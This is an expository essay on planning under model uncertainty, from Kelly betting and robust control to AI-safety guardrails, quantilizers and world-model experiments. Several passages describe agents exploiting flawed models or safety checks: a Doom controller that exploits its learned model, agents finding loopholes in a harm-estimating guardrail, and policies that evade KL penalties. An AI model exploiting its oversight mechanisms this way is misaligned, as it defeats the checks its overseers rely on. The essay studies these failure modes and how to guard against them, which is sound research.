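Weather forecasters face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They run a model repeatedly from slightly different starting points and estimate the forecast's variance from the spread of the runs, which together are called an ensemble. The spread is often too small because there are few runs and all of them share the model's faults. In 1999, the meteorologists Jeffrey Anderson and Stephen Anderson used a remedy now known as covariance inflation. Before including new observations, they multiplied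 each run's distance from the ensemble's average by a constant factor. A factor of 1.05, for example, raises the estimated variance by about 10%.

Inflating the forecast variance too much is usually safer than inflating it too little. If a filter measures the state directly and gives its forecast no weight, its error variance is still only R, the variance of the measurement noise, whereas its error can be any size if it gives its measurements no weight.

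The agent can also check its own record for the error. In the example with both variances equal to 1, the differences between measurements and forecasts should have a variance of 2, but the overprecise filter predicts 1.25. A few hundred comparisons would reveal the discrepancy, but not whether it comes from the forecast or the sensor. If the agent attributes it to the sensor, it will raise R and give the data even less weight.

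### How accurate the model has to be

An agent that learns a and b from data could treat its estimates as the truth. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) defend this approach in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proving that for small enough ε, estimates that are off by at most ε add at most a constant times ε² to the cost. The cost is nearly flat around the best feedback rule, so a small error in the rule does very little harm.

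Quadrupling the agent's data typically halves the errors in its estimates, which cuts this bound on the extra cost to a quarter. The bound proved in earlier work for a controller designed to withstand model error is proportional to the error ε, so it only halves. Ignoring the uncertainty is therefore the better policy with enough data.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, simulated a slightly unstable system with three state variables and repeated the learning process 100 times. After 60 trials of six steps each, the controller designed without allowing for uncertainty in the learned model stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 cases. It often performed better than the controllers that allowed for uncertainty when it worked, but nothing warned the user when it failed. The method that allows for uncertainty reports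 that it can't find a solution if the uncertainty is too large.

A one-dimensional version shows how the failure can arise. As in the experiment, suppose that deviations grow by 1% a step without control, and that corrections are penalized 1,000 times as heavily as deviations of the same size. If the agent estimates a at 0.95 instead of 1.01, it thinks deviations die out by themselves and chooses a K of only 0.009. With that K, it expects deviations to shrink by 6% a step, but they actually grow by 0.1%. An error of only 6% in the estimate makes the agent's corrections too weak to stop the growth.

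The two papers, which share three authors, don't contradict each other. Mania and colleagues say that their method can guarantee stability only when ε is much smaller than the careful method requires, and that an agent with moderate uncertainty should allow for model error. They also show that no single limit on ε works for every system. For example, if the true b is tiny, a tiny error can lead the agent to estimate it as zero, and then it can't compute a stabilising rule.

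*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* also tested a compromise that uses the estimated error only to rule out unstable controllers and otherwise minimises the model's predicted cost. This performed nearly ten times better than the method that also tried to limit the worst-case cost. Mania and colleagues explain that once the error is small, the stability requirement no longer affects the choice, so the agent picks the same controller it would have picked if it had ignored its uncertainty. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the general approach as learning a coarse model, estimating its error and choosing a controller that works for every system within that error.

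The guarantee holds only if the estimated error is at least as large as the true error. Dean and colleagues estimated the error by repeatedly simulating the learning process. Their estimates were typically about twice the true error, which made their controllers only modestly worse. An agent that estimates half the true error can pass the stability check with a controller that doesn't stabilise the real system.

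## Theory of the remedies: wider distributions and worst-case planning

An agent that suspects its forecasts are too narrow can correct for this in two ways. With variance inflation, it widens the outcome distribution, much as engineers add fictitious noise to a filter, and then chooses by average utility as before. With pessimism, it ranks plans by a low estimate of their value instead of the average. These corrections can push an agent in opposite directions, even though both sound cautious.

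### Where the two remedies disagree

Suppose a fund manager can take a sure gain of 2 or make a bet whose result is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a true standard deviation of 8. If the manager takes all the gains and losses, the bet is worth 0 on average, however wide the distribution. Now suppose the manager keeps the gains but investors bear the losses, so the manager can't end up below 0. The table compares the average result with a pessimistic measure, the tenth percentile, which the result exceeds 90% of the time.

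| Believed standard deviation | Average, losses in full | Average, losses capped | Tenth percentile, losses in full | Tenth percentile, losses capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.60 | −5.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3.19 | −10.3 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 6.38 | −20.5 | 0 |

Variance inflation changes nothing when the manager bears full losses, but it encourages gambling when the manager's losses are capped. A manager with capped losses and k = 0.5 values the bet at 1.60 and takes the sure 2. After correcting the spread, the manager values the bet at 3.19 and takes it. The forecast is now accurate, but the investors lose 3.19 on average. A manager who ranks options by their tenth percentile takes the sure 2 in both cases, which protects the investors. If the losses really do stop at 0 and there are no investors to harm, however, this rule gives up a good bet.

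Inflating the variance leaves the expected value of a linear payoff unchanged only if the mean stays the same. An agent also lowers the mean if it raises its estimate of its own errors and then shrinks the value of its best-looking plan accordingly. The agent comparing ten plans should have cut its expectation from 1.74 to 1.09 in this way.

### Fractional Kelly betting

Gamblers who stake a fixed fraction f of Kelly's amount are inflating the variance, whether or not they think of it that way. Multiplying the stake by f has the same effect as multiplying the believed variance by 1/f, so half Kelly amounts to raising the believed standard deviation by 41%. An agent that already underestimates the spread stakes 1/k² times the right amount, and the fraction reduces this to

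$$c=\frac{f}{k^2}$$

The share of the best growth that it keeps is again 2c − c².

| k | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −800% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.71 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 95% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 44% |
| 2 | 44% | 23% | 12% |

Half Kelly keeps 75% of the growth if the agent was right about the spread (k = 1), but none of it if k = 0.5. Quarter Kelly corrects k = 0.5 exactly, but a well-calibrated agent that uses it loses more than half its growth. An agent that knows only that its k is between 0.5 and 1 can stake 40% of Kelly's amount, which keeps at least 64% of the growth across that range. Choosing the fraction by its worst result over the range is already a form of pessimism about k.

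The 75% figure holds roughly for simple bets too. Hakobyan and Lototsky consider an even-money bet on a coin that favours the gambler 75% of the time. Under Kelly's rule, the gambler stakes half their wealth, and the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.13 per bet. Staking half as much still gives about 0.10. They also prove that maximising average growth minus any positive multiple of its variance leads to a stake below Kelly's. With a multiple of 1, the best stake on this coin is about 20% of wealth, which reduces average growth to 0.08 and its variance from 0.22 to 0.03.

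Fractional Kelly also protects against errors in the mean, but an agent can't use the same reduction for both purposes. In *The Axiomatic Trader*, Li (2026) derives the best fraction for an agent that knows the spread of returns but has only a noisy estimate of its advantage. This fraction equals α, the weight Smith and Winkler use to shrink a plan's estimated value. If the estimation errors vary as much as the true advantages do across strategies, the agent should bet half Kelly even when k = 1. If k is also 0.5, the right fraction is αk², or one eighth, so an agent that follows the half-Kelly convention stakes four times as much as it should. Li also warns of the opposite mistake, where an agent shrinks its estimates and then reduces its stakes again for the same reason.

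### Robust bets at the racetrack

Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, compared the remedies on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse between 2002 and 2016. A regression estimated each horse's chance of winning from factors such as its age, its jockey's record and the final odds, and also gave the uncertainty in its coefficients. Standard Kelly betting ignored this uncertainty. A second method applied variance inflation by averaging the winning chances over this uncertainty. A third, robust method applied pessimism by choosing bets to maximize the growth they were expected to reach with a probability of 90%, 95% or 99%. Each method started with 500, and the results are averages over five sets of 1,200 races.

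| Method | Final wealth | Races bet on | Average bet per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Kelly | 1,039 | 493 | 12.6 |
| Half Kelly | 743 | 493 | 5.4 |
| Kelly with averaged chances | 1,044 | 502 | 12.9 |
| Robust, 90% | 1,087 | 294 | 18.5 |
| Robust, 99% | 1,244 | 250 | 21.1 |

Averaging made almost no difference, because it changed the estimated chances by only about 0.001. A horse either wins or loses, so uncertainty about its chance affects an averaging bettor only by changing the estimated chance. Pessimism had a larger effect. The robust bettor bet on 40–49% fewer races than the standard Kelly bettor but, unexpectedly, staked more on each, so the total amount staked was 13–15% lower.

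This is weak evidence that pessimism helps. There were only five sets of races, and one lucky run can dominate an average of final wealth. Metel also describes fitting the regression and simulating the bets on the same subset of races. That would make every method look better than it is, especially full Kelly, because the danger of overbetting comes from estimates that fail on new races. Half Kelly's poor result is therefore not a reason to avoid it on future races.

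### Planning for the worst distribution

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis for a pessimistic decision rule called maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each plan's expected utility under every distribution in the set, and ranks the plans by their lowest result. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. It places a value of 40 on a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, and the same value on a ticket that pays 100 if it stays dry, although the two together are sure to pay 100. An agent that averages evenly over the range values each ticket at 50.

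The theory doesn't determine how large the set should be. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two economists who borrowed from control theory, start from a single model q and let an imaginary opponent replace it with any other distribution p, at a price. The price is θ times the relative entropy R(p‖q), the average amount of evidence that one observation from p would provide against q. The agent then values a plan at

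$$\min_p\left\{E_p[u]+\theta\,R(p\|q)\right\}$$

Suppose utility equals the payoff, and q is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation b. The opponent does best by lowering the mean by some amount d and leaving the spread alone, which has a relative entropy of d²/(2b²). The agent loses d, and the opponent pays θd²/(2b²). The opponent's best choice is d = b²/θ, which leaves the plan with a value of

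$$m-\frac{b^2}{2\theta}$$

An agent with linear utility that doubts its model therefore behaves exactly like a risk-averse agent that trusts it.

Another version gives the opponent a budget instead of a price. It may choose any distribution whose relative entropy is at most η, a set known as a relative-entropy ball. The opponent spends the whole budget on lowering the mean, so the plan is worth

$$m-b\sqrt{2\eta}$$

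Both formulas are meant to guard against errors in the model, but they set the size of those errors using b, the believed standard deviation, which comes from the same model. The protection therefore shrinks when the agent is overprecise. An agent with k = 0.5 gets half the intended protection from the ball and a quarter from the penalty.

A Wasserstein ball avoids this. It contains every distribution that the opponent can make by moving the model's probability an average distance of at most r, measured in units of the payoff. The opponent can shift the whole distribution down by r, whether it is wide or narrow. The table shows a plan with a mean payoff of 6 and a true standard deviation of 8. Each method is set so that a calibrated agent values the plan at −2 and prefers to do nothing.

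| Method | Setting | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-entropy penalty | θ = 4 | −2 | +4 |
| Relative-entropy ball | η = 0.5 | −2 | +2 |
| Average of the worst 38% of outcomes | Λ = 2.63 | −2 | +2 |
| Wasserstein ball | r = 8 | −2 | −2 |

The agent with k = 0.5 accepts the plan under the first three methods. In the second row, the true distribution isn't in the set, since its relative entropy from the model is 0.81. The problem is worse if the model gives some outcome zero probability, as it does for the agent that has seen 50 wins and concludes that losses are impossible, because every distribution in a relative-entropy ball then also gives that outcome zero probability, however large η is. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give the outcome positive probability.

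But a Wasserstein ball with a fixed radius subtracts the same amount from the value of a plan the agent has carried out a thousand times as from one it has never tried. If payoffs are linear and the stakes are equal, this doesn't change the ranking of the plans, so it doesn't reduce the optimizer's curse. It only makes the agent more willing to do nothing or stake less. To penalize unfamiliar plans more, the designer has to set a separate radius for each kind of plan, preferably based on the size of past forecast errors rather than on the model's predicted spread.

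Li prefers the method in the third row. It assumes the future will consist of the same situations as the past, but bad ones may occur up to Λ times as often. With Λ = 4, market conditions that made up 10% of the record could make up 40% of the future. The worst case is then the average over the worst 1/Λ of the record. The method fails if the future contains something new, which Li illustrates with Bertrand Russell's chicken, fed every morning until the farmer wrings its neck. No finite Λ covers an event that never appears in the record. Li also proves that past data can't determine Λ, so the user has to assume a value.

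### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Researchers have proposed worst-case planning for AI systems that might be able to do irreparable harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that assigns prior probabilities to a countable set of world models and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then scores each policy by its expected reward in whichever selected model is worst for that policy, and follows the policy with the highest score.

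Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action for it. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor would get more reward in that world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

The main guarantee concerns events that have never happened. Suppose the set includes a model that matches the real world until some event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model any more than against the truth. If it stays among the models the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

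$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where w_E is the prior probability of the model that predicts disaster. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. But if w_E is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. An approximation that keeps only a few likely models would lose the protection, because it would discard the disaster model early on.

The proof assumes that the true world is in the set. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption mild by including every computable world model, but no computer could then run the agent. They also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor and almost stops asking for help, though they don't say how long this takes. The drawback is that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and would leave the first use of a new vaccine to the mentor. But it doesn't simply copy the mentor. If the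 mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better action.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to earlier guarantees that an agent will match its mentor from its current state onward. An agent that has already wrecked its car could meet such a guarantee, because the mentor couldn't drive the wrecked car either. They instead compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same point. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Its total shortfall against this mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time, even if some mistakes are irreversible and the agent never sees the same situation twice.

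Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one mostly carries over to similar ones, rather than assuming that it has a list of models containing the truth. An agent that overestimates this similarity would ask too rarely. The guarantee also weakens quickly with the number of dimensions n needed to describe a situation, because the bound on the total shortfall grows with time to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension, and about four million times as many in ten.

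### Guardrails that bound the risk of harm

A separate system could instead check an agent's actions and block the dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If nine members put the risk of an action at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%, the average is about 5%, which is about ten times too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

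The guardrail assigns each theory a probability and ranks the theories from most to least probable. It counts a theory as credible if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the risk of harm under any credible theory exceeds a chosen limit. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate among the credible theories. The guarantee does not apply if the true theory has a prior probability of zero.

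Bengio and colleagues tested this in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and an explosion ended the episode if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. The averaging guardrail prevented all deaths when its limit was strict enough. In this test, the choice of limit seems to have mattered about as much as the choice between averaging and pessimism.

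The paper leaves open how to keep a guardrail from being far too cautious, and whether an agent could learn to find loopholes in the estimated risk. The second problem is another case of the optimizer's curse, because an agent that searches for profitable actions the guardrail will allow tends to find those whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

A sequel, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), examines whether training would produce an honest guardrail. It proposes training a system only to predict, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. The paper proves that, under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, this method is unlikely to produce a predictor that understates harm in the coordinated way a catastrophe would require. The guarantee is defined relative to what an ideal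 reasoner would believe given the same data, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. A guardrail that is overprecise because its data contain no disasters could satisfy the theorem and still fail to prevent a disaster.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself. Her quantilizer, published in 2016, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q, instead of taking the best. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so on average it does at most ten times as much harm as drawing actions from that distribution.

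Suppose one in a thousand plans that a person might choose is a disaster that the world model greatly overrates. An agent that compares 10,000 such plans and takes the best-looking one will almost certainly choose a disaster. The quantilizer does so at most 1% of the time. This limit holds whatever the world model's spread, and even if the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. But the quantilizer is safe only if ten times the base distribution's average harm is tolerable.

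The quantilizer also gives up good plans. In the earlier example, where the true values of plans and the errors in their estimates both have a variance of 1, a random plan from the top tenth is worth 1.24 on average, compared with 2.29 for the best-looking of 1,000 plans. Maximising is better unless a few of the errors are enormous, in which case quantilizing is better.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the agent's objective can understate an action's true value. Without such a limit, pure imitation has the best guarantee. In all three simulated tasks, which had deliberately flawed objectives, quantilizers beat agents that maximised the objective. They clearly beat imitation only in a hopping-robot task. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in a pinball game,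 even though the pinball game was the only task that met the theorem's conditions.

The limit also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately. If each step can become ten times as likely, a disaster that takes five steps in a row can become 100,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about how harm is distributed, and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

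*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the benefits of such limits are unlikely to justify the drawbacks, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, including the harmless part. It is also hard to choose how strict the limits should be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that when a system selects harder for a flawed score, true quality may rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If quality rises and then falls, there is a best amount of selection, but finding that amount requires some measure of true quality.

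A penalty aimed at unfamiliar options may reduce performance less. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem and a second model score them. With 512 answers, the highest-scoring one was correct 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. They then trained a separate network to predict the scoring model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted a penalty from an answer's score when this network predicted badly. Accuracy rose to 81.1%. The penalty doesn't rely on the scoring model's confidence, so it can work even if that model is overprecise. Choosing by the penalty alone gave 80.3%, so most of the gain came from avoiding unusual answers.

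Quantilizers and penalties for unusual behaviour both rely on an estimate of what is usual, and widening that distribution can do harm. Developers often fine-tune language models with a penalty on the relative entropy between the new behaviour and that of an earlier model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that an imitator that is properly uncertain can't rule out much in an unfamiliar situation. If it gives a probability of one in a thousand to something the person would never do, an agent can do it every time for a penalty of only 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. They prove that after any simple unprecedented event, some policies earn nearly the highest possible reward and incur only a small penalty, however safely the people in the data behaved. Widening the imitator's distribution would reduce the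 penalty for those policies further.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic about what the person would do. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the person gives it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If any credible model rules out an action, that action gets a probability of zero, and the penalty for taking it is infinite. They couldn't test this version, because computing it exactly is as infeasible as computing Cohen and Hutter's agent.

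## Experiments with agents that plan in a learned world model

Researchers can test the theory by comparing two versions of an agent, one that accounts for uncertainty and one that ignores it. In these experiments, agents played a video game, swung up pendulums, controlled simulated robots and stocked a supermarket. Ignoring uncertainty often ruined their plans. But the failed plans weren't always reckless, and the two versions usually differed in other ways besides the width of their forecasts.

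### How the agent learns, and how its errors add up

An agent that plans in a learned world model usually begins by acting in the real environment, often at random, and recording what happens. It trains the model on these records to predict the next state from the current state and action. The agent then uses the model to search for a good plan or policy, tries it in the real environment, and adds the new records to its data.

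When data are scarce, many models fit them equally well. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) describes the danger of picking one and treating it as certain, which researchers call model bias. An agent designed to learn from few trials faces this danger throughout its training.

To look several steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. Suppose the error at each step has a standard deviation of s, and the errors add up. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the total error after T steps has a standard deviation of s√T. If the same error repeats at every step, the standard deviation is sT. After 25 steps, the total is 5s for independent errors and 25s for repeated ones. An agent that mistakes repeated errors for independent ones therefore has a k of 1/√T,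 which falls to 0.5 after four steps.

For example, suppose a wheeled robot slips at random by about 1 cm per step. The step length in its model is also off by a constant but unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. After 100 steps, slipping contributes a standard deviation of 10 cm and the step-length error contributes 50 cm, which combine to 51 cm. If the robot treats the step-length error as fresh noise at every step, it calculates a standard deviation of only 11 cm, close to the 10 cm it would get by ignoring that error.

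Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tested both the assumption that model errors vary from step to step and the assumption that they persist. Their planning method, PETS, uses an ensemble of five neural networks and simulates 20 paths for each candidate plan. One version picks a network at random at every step of a path, so the networks' errors partly cancel. The other uses the same network for the whole path, so its errors persist. This second version also keeps uncertainty due to chance separate from uncertainty due to ignorance along the whole path.

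In the random walk that Frauenknecht and colleagues simulated, redrawing the network at every step made the imagined paths spread too widely. This is consistent with the formula, because redrawing produces more spread than chance alone but can still produce less than it should, given the agent's ignorance.

PILCO, an influential earlier method, also treats model error as noise drawn anew at each step. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) say that this can understate the model's uncertainty, but that another of PILCO's approximations typically widens its forecasts.

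### The game without fireballs

The best-known demonstration is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It uses a version of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved when the player averages more than 750 over 100 games.

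Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside this model. An evolutionary algorithm tried 64 versions of the controller at a time, scored each by its average survival over 16 imagined games, and generated new versions from the most successful ones. The controller played the real game only after this training.

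The model's forecast of the next frame is a mixture of five normal distributions, so it can represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster shooting or not shooting. A setting called the temperature controls how random the imagined game is. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Lower temperatures narrow the distribution, and higher ones widen it.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
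|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived almost to the time limit in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found that the monsters in this low-variance model never shot fireballs, whatever the player did, so the controller had learned to survive only in a room without fireballs.

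The usual formula for temperature shows how this can happen. A temperature τ multiplies the standard deviation of each normal distribution in the mixture by √τ. It also raises each distribution's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At τ = 0.1, the first change gives a k of about 0.32, if the learned spread was right. The second change is far more drastic. With only two possibilities and a 10% probability that the monster shoots, it reduces that probability to about one in 3.5 billion.

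Removing the fireballs also raises the average survival time, so the narrow model had the wrong average as well as the wrong spread. The experiment is good evidence that an overconfident world model can ruin a policy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variance.

The controller also exploited the model when the model did produce fireballs. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting during some games, or that extinguished fireballs as they formed. It could do this partly because it had access to the model's internal state. Such model exploitation is closely related to the optimizer's curse. Raising the temperature makes these strategies less reliable.

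The model also understated risk by counting the player as dead only if the predicted probability of death was above 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber used this rule because they found it more stable than drawing the outcome at random. In principle, a controller could face a predicted 40% risk of death at every step and survive indefinitely in the model.

Widening the distribution a little beyond what the model had learned gave the best average score in the real game, but widening it further lowered the average. At a temperature of 1.30, the average was about 31% below its peak, though the agent played less riskily and its results varied much less. Finding the best temperature required tests in the real game, because scores in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose.

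The figures after the ± signs show how much the scores varied over 100 games. With that much variation, the difference between 193 and 210 could easily be chance. The advantage of a temperature of 1.15 over 1.00 is larger than chance would normally produce over 100 games, but the variation between games doesn't show how much the scores would change if Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controllers again.

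Random play was enough to teach the model this simple game. For harder tasks, a longer version of the paper recommends alternating between training and collecting new data, and rewarding the agent for visiting places where the model predicts badly. That would expose the model's errors, but only works if the agent can safely make mistakes while it explores.

### An agent that never learns to balance

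Deisenroth and colleagues used PILCO for a more direct comparison. Each agent had to push a simulated cart along a track so that a hanging pendulum swung up and stayed balanced. The world model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose forecasts become less certain as the agent moves away from its data. The agent that used the full forecast succeeded in 94.52% of tests, while the one that used only the average prediction and ignored the model's uncertainty about it succeeded in none.

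The second agent failed because it couldn't start learning. Random pushes rarely bring the pendulum near the top, so the model's predictions there are guesses. If the agent uses only the average prediction, its simulated paths are essentially arbitrary and don't reach the target. Small changes to the policy then seem to make no difference, and learning stalls.

The cost function makes this worse. If d is the distance between the tip of the pendulum and its target, the cost at each step is

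$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\times 0.25^2}\right)$$

with distances in metres. The cost is almost flat far from the target. The pendulum is half a metre long, so when it hangs straight down, its tip is 1 m below the target. Suppose an untried action leaves the average forecast there, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 m along the line to the target. On average, the action then avoids about 9% of the maximum cost. An agent with k = 0.5 expects it to avoid only 1.3%, and an agent that ignores the spread expects 0.03%. The overprecise agent sees almost no reason to try the action, like the buyer who turns down a good long-shot ticket. Near the target the preference reverses, because a wide forecast now includes many costly misses.

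A version of PILCO that approximates the model by a straight line around the average forecast needs five to ten times less computation, but it can make the forecast too narrow. It succeeded in about 83% of tests on the cart and pendulum, compared with about 95% for the slower version, and in about 80% of tests on a two-link pendulum, compared with about 95%. Deisenroth and colleagues explain that the faster version tends to get stuck on mediocre policies, largely because it underestimates variance, and that the problem often grows over longer forecasts. This comparison is closer to a moderate error in k than the one that ended in complete failure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of underestimating variance, since the approximation can also shift the average.

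Wide forecasts can lead an agent to act cautiously as well as to explore. In related work, PILCO learned to steer a robot around obstacles and never hit one, even during training. While the model's predictions were still uncertain, the policy kept the robot well away from the obstacles.

### Does the planner need the spread?

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so Chua and colleagues used neural networks in PETS. At every step, PETS compares many sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again. The researchers tested it on the cart and pendulum, on a robot arm that reached for and pushed objects, and on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. On the half-cheetah, it needed about an eighth as much data as one leading method without a world model, and 1/125 as much as another.

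Chua and colleagues also compared four kinds of world model. The worst was a single network that predicted one outcome for each action. A single network that predicted a spread of outcomes did better, as did an ensemble of networks that each predicted one outcome. An ensemble in which every network predicted a spread did best on every task except the cart and pendulum.

Several networks together usually predict the average more accurately than one, so an ensemble can improve the mean as well as the spread, and this ranking does not by itself show that planners need to know their uncertainty. A cleaner test keeps the world model fixed and changes only how the planner uses it. Chua and colleagues tried one method that ignores the spread and follows the average prediction. They concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the planning method, and that more advanced ways of carrying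 uncertainty forward brought only minor improvements. Much of the gain in these tasks therefore probably came from better learning.

The results also show little sign that it mattered much in practice whether errors were persistent or redrawn, despite the large gap between sT and s√T. Frequent replanning is a likely reason, since an agent that observes the true state after every action can correct its course before errors accumulate.

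The spread of predictions mattered more under harder conditions. When Chua and colleagues added random noise to the cart's movements, the agent generally performed consistently only with an ensemble and a planner that used the ensemble's spread. Looking too far ahead also hurt planners that followed a single prediction. In the other planners, the imagined paths spread apart over time, so the distant, unpredictable future has less influence on the choice of action.

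A network that predicts the variance of its own forecasts can still fail in unfamiliar situations. Training rewards accurate variances only where there are data, so elsewhere the predicted variance can take any value. Chua and colleagues saw it sometimes collapse to zero or become extremely large. They limited it to the range the network had predicted on its training data, which prevents a collapse but doesn't make the forecast correct. Disagreement between networks in an ensemble can also warn that a situation is unfamiliar.

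### Recalibrating a demand forecast

An agent can correct the spread of its forecasts by comparing past forecasts with their outcomes. If outcomes fall below the forecast's 90th percentile only 80% of the time, recalibration relabels that point as the 80th percentile and treats the other percentiles in the same way. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues tested this in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with a simulated shop that sells perishable goods.

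The world model predicted demand for the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. It learned from sales between January 2014 and May 2016, and the test covered the following three months. Each day, the agent compared 5,000 random sequences of orders for the next five days and placed the first day's orders from the best one. It lost a point for every spoiled item and for every item a customer wanted but couldn't buy. A third shop followed a simple rule of stocking 1.5 times expected demand.

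| | Recalibrated forecast | Original forecast | Fixed factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items shipped | 332,150 | 319,692 | 338,011 |
| Items wasted | 7,466 (2.2%) | 3,148 (1.0%) | 13,699 (4.1%) |
| Items out of stock | 9,327 (2.8%) | 17,358 (5.4%) | 11,817 (3.5%) |
| Total reward | −16,793 | −20,506 | −25,516 |

Recalibration more than doubled the waste, but it nearly halved the shortages and reduced the total loss by 18%. (The paper's text gives a gain of 14%, which doesn't match these totals.)

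A forecast that is too narrow can cause this pattern. Suppose a shop's daily demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and each unsold item costs a quarter as much as a missed sale because the shop can usually sell it later. The shop should stock about 117 items. With k = 0.5 it stocks only 108, and the average shortage doubles from 2.2 to 4.5 items a day. But a forecast with the right spread and too low a mean would also cause shortages, and recalibration can correct both errors. If unsold goods spoiled the same day, an unsold item would cost as much as a missed sale, and the shop should stock the median demand. Then k would make no difference if the forecast were symmetric and centred on the right value.

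The agent with the fixed factor of 1.5 did worst overall, wasting the most and still running out more often than the recalibrated agent. The factor adds the same proportional margin to every item, so the agent can overstock steady sellers and understock unpredictable ones. A safety margin works better if it depends on how uncertain each forecast is.

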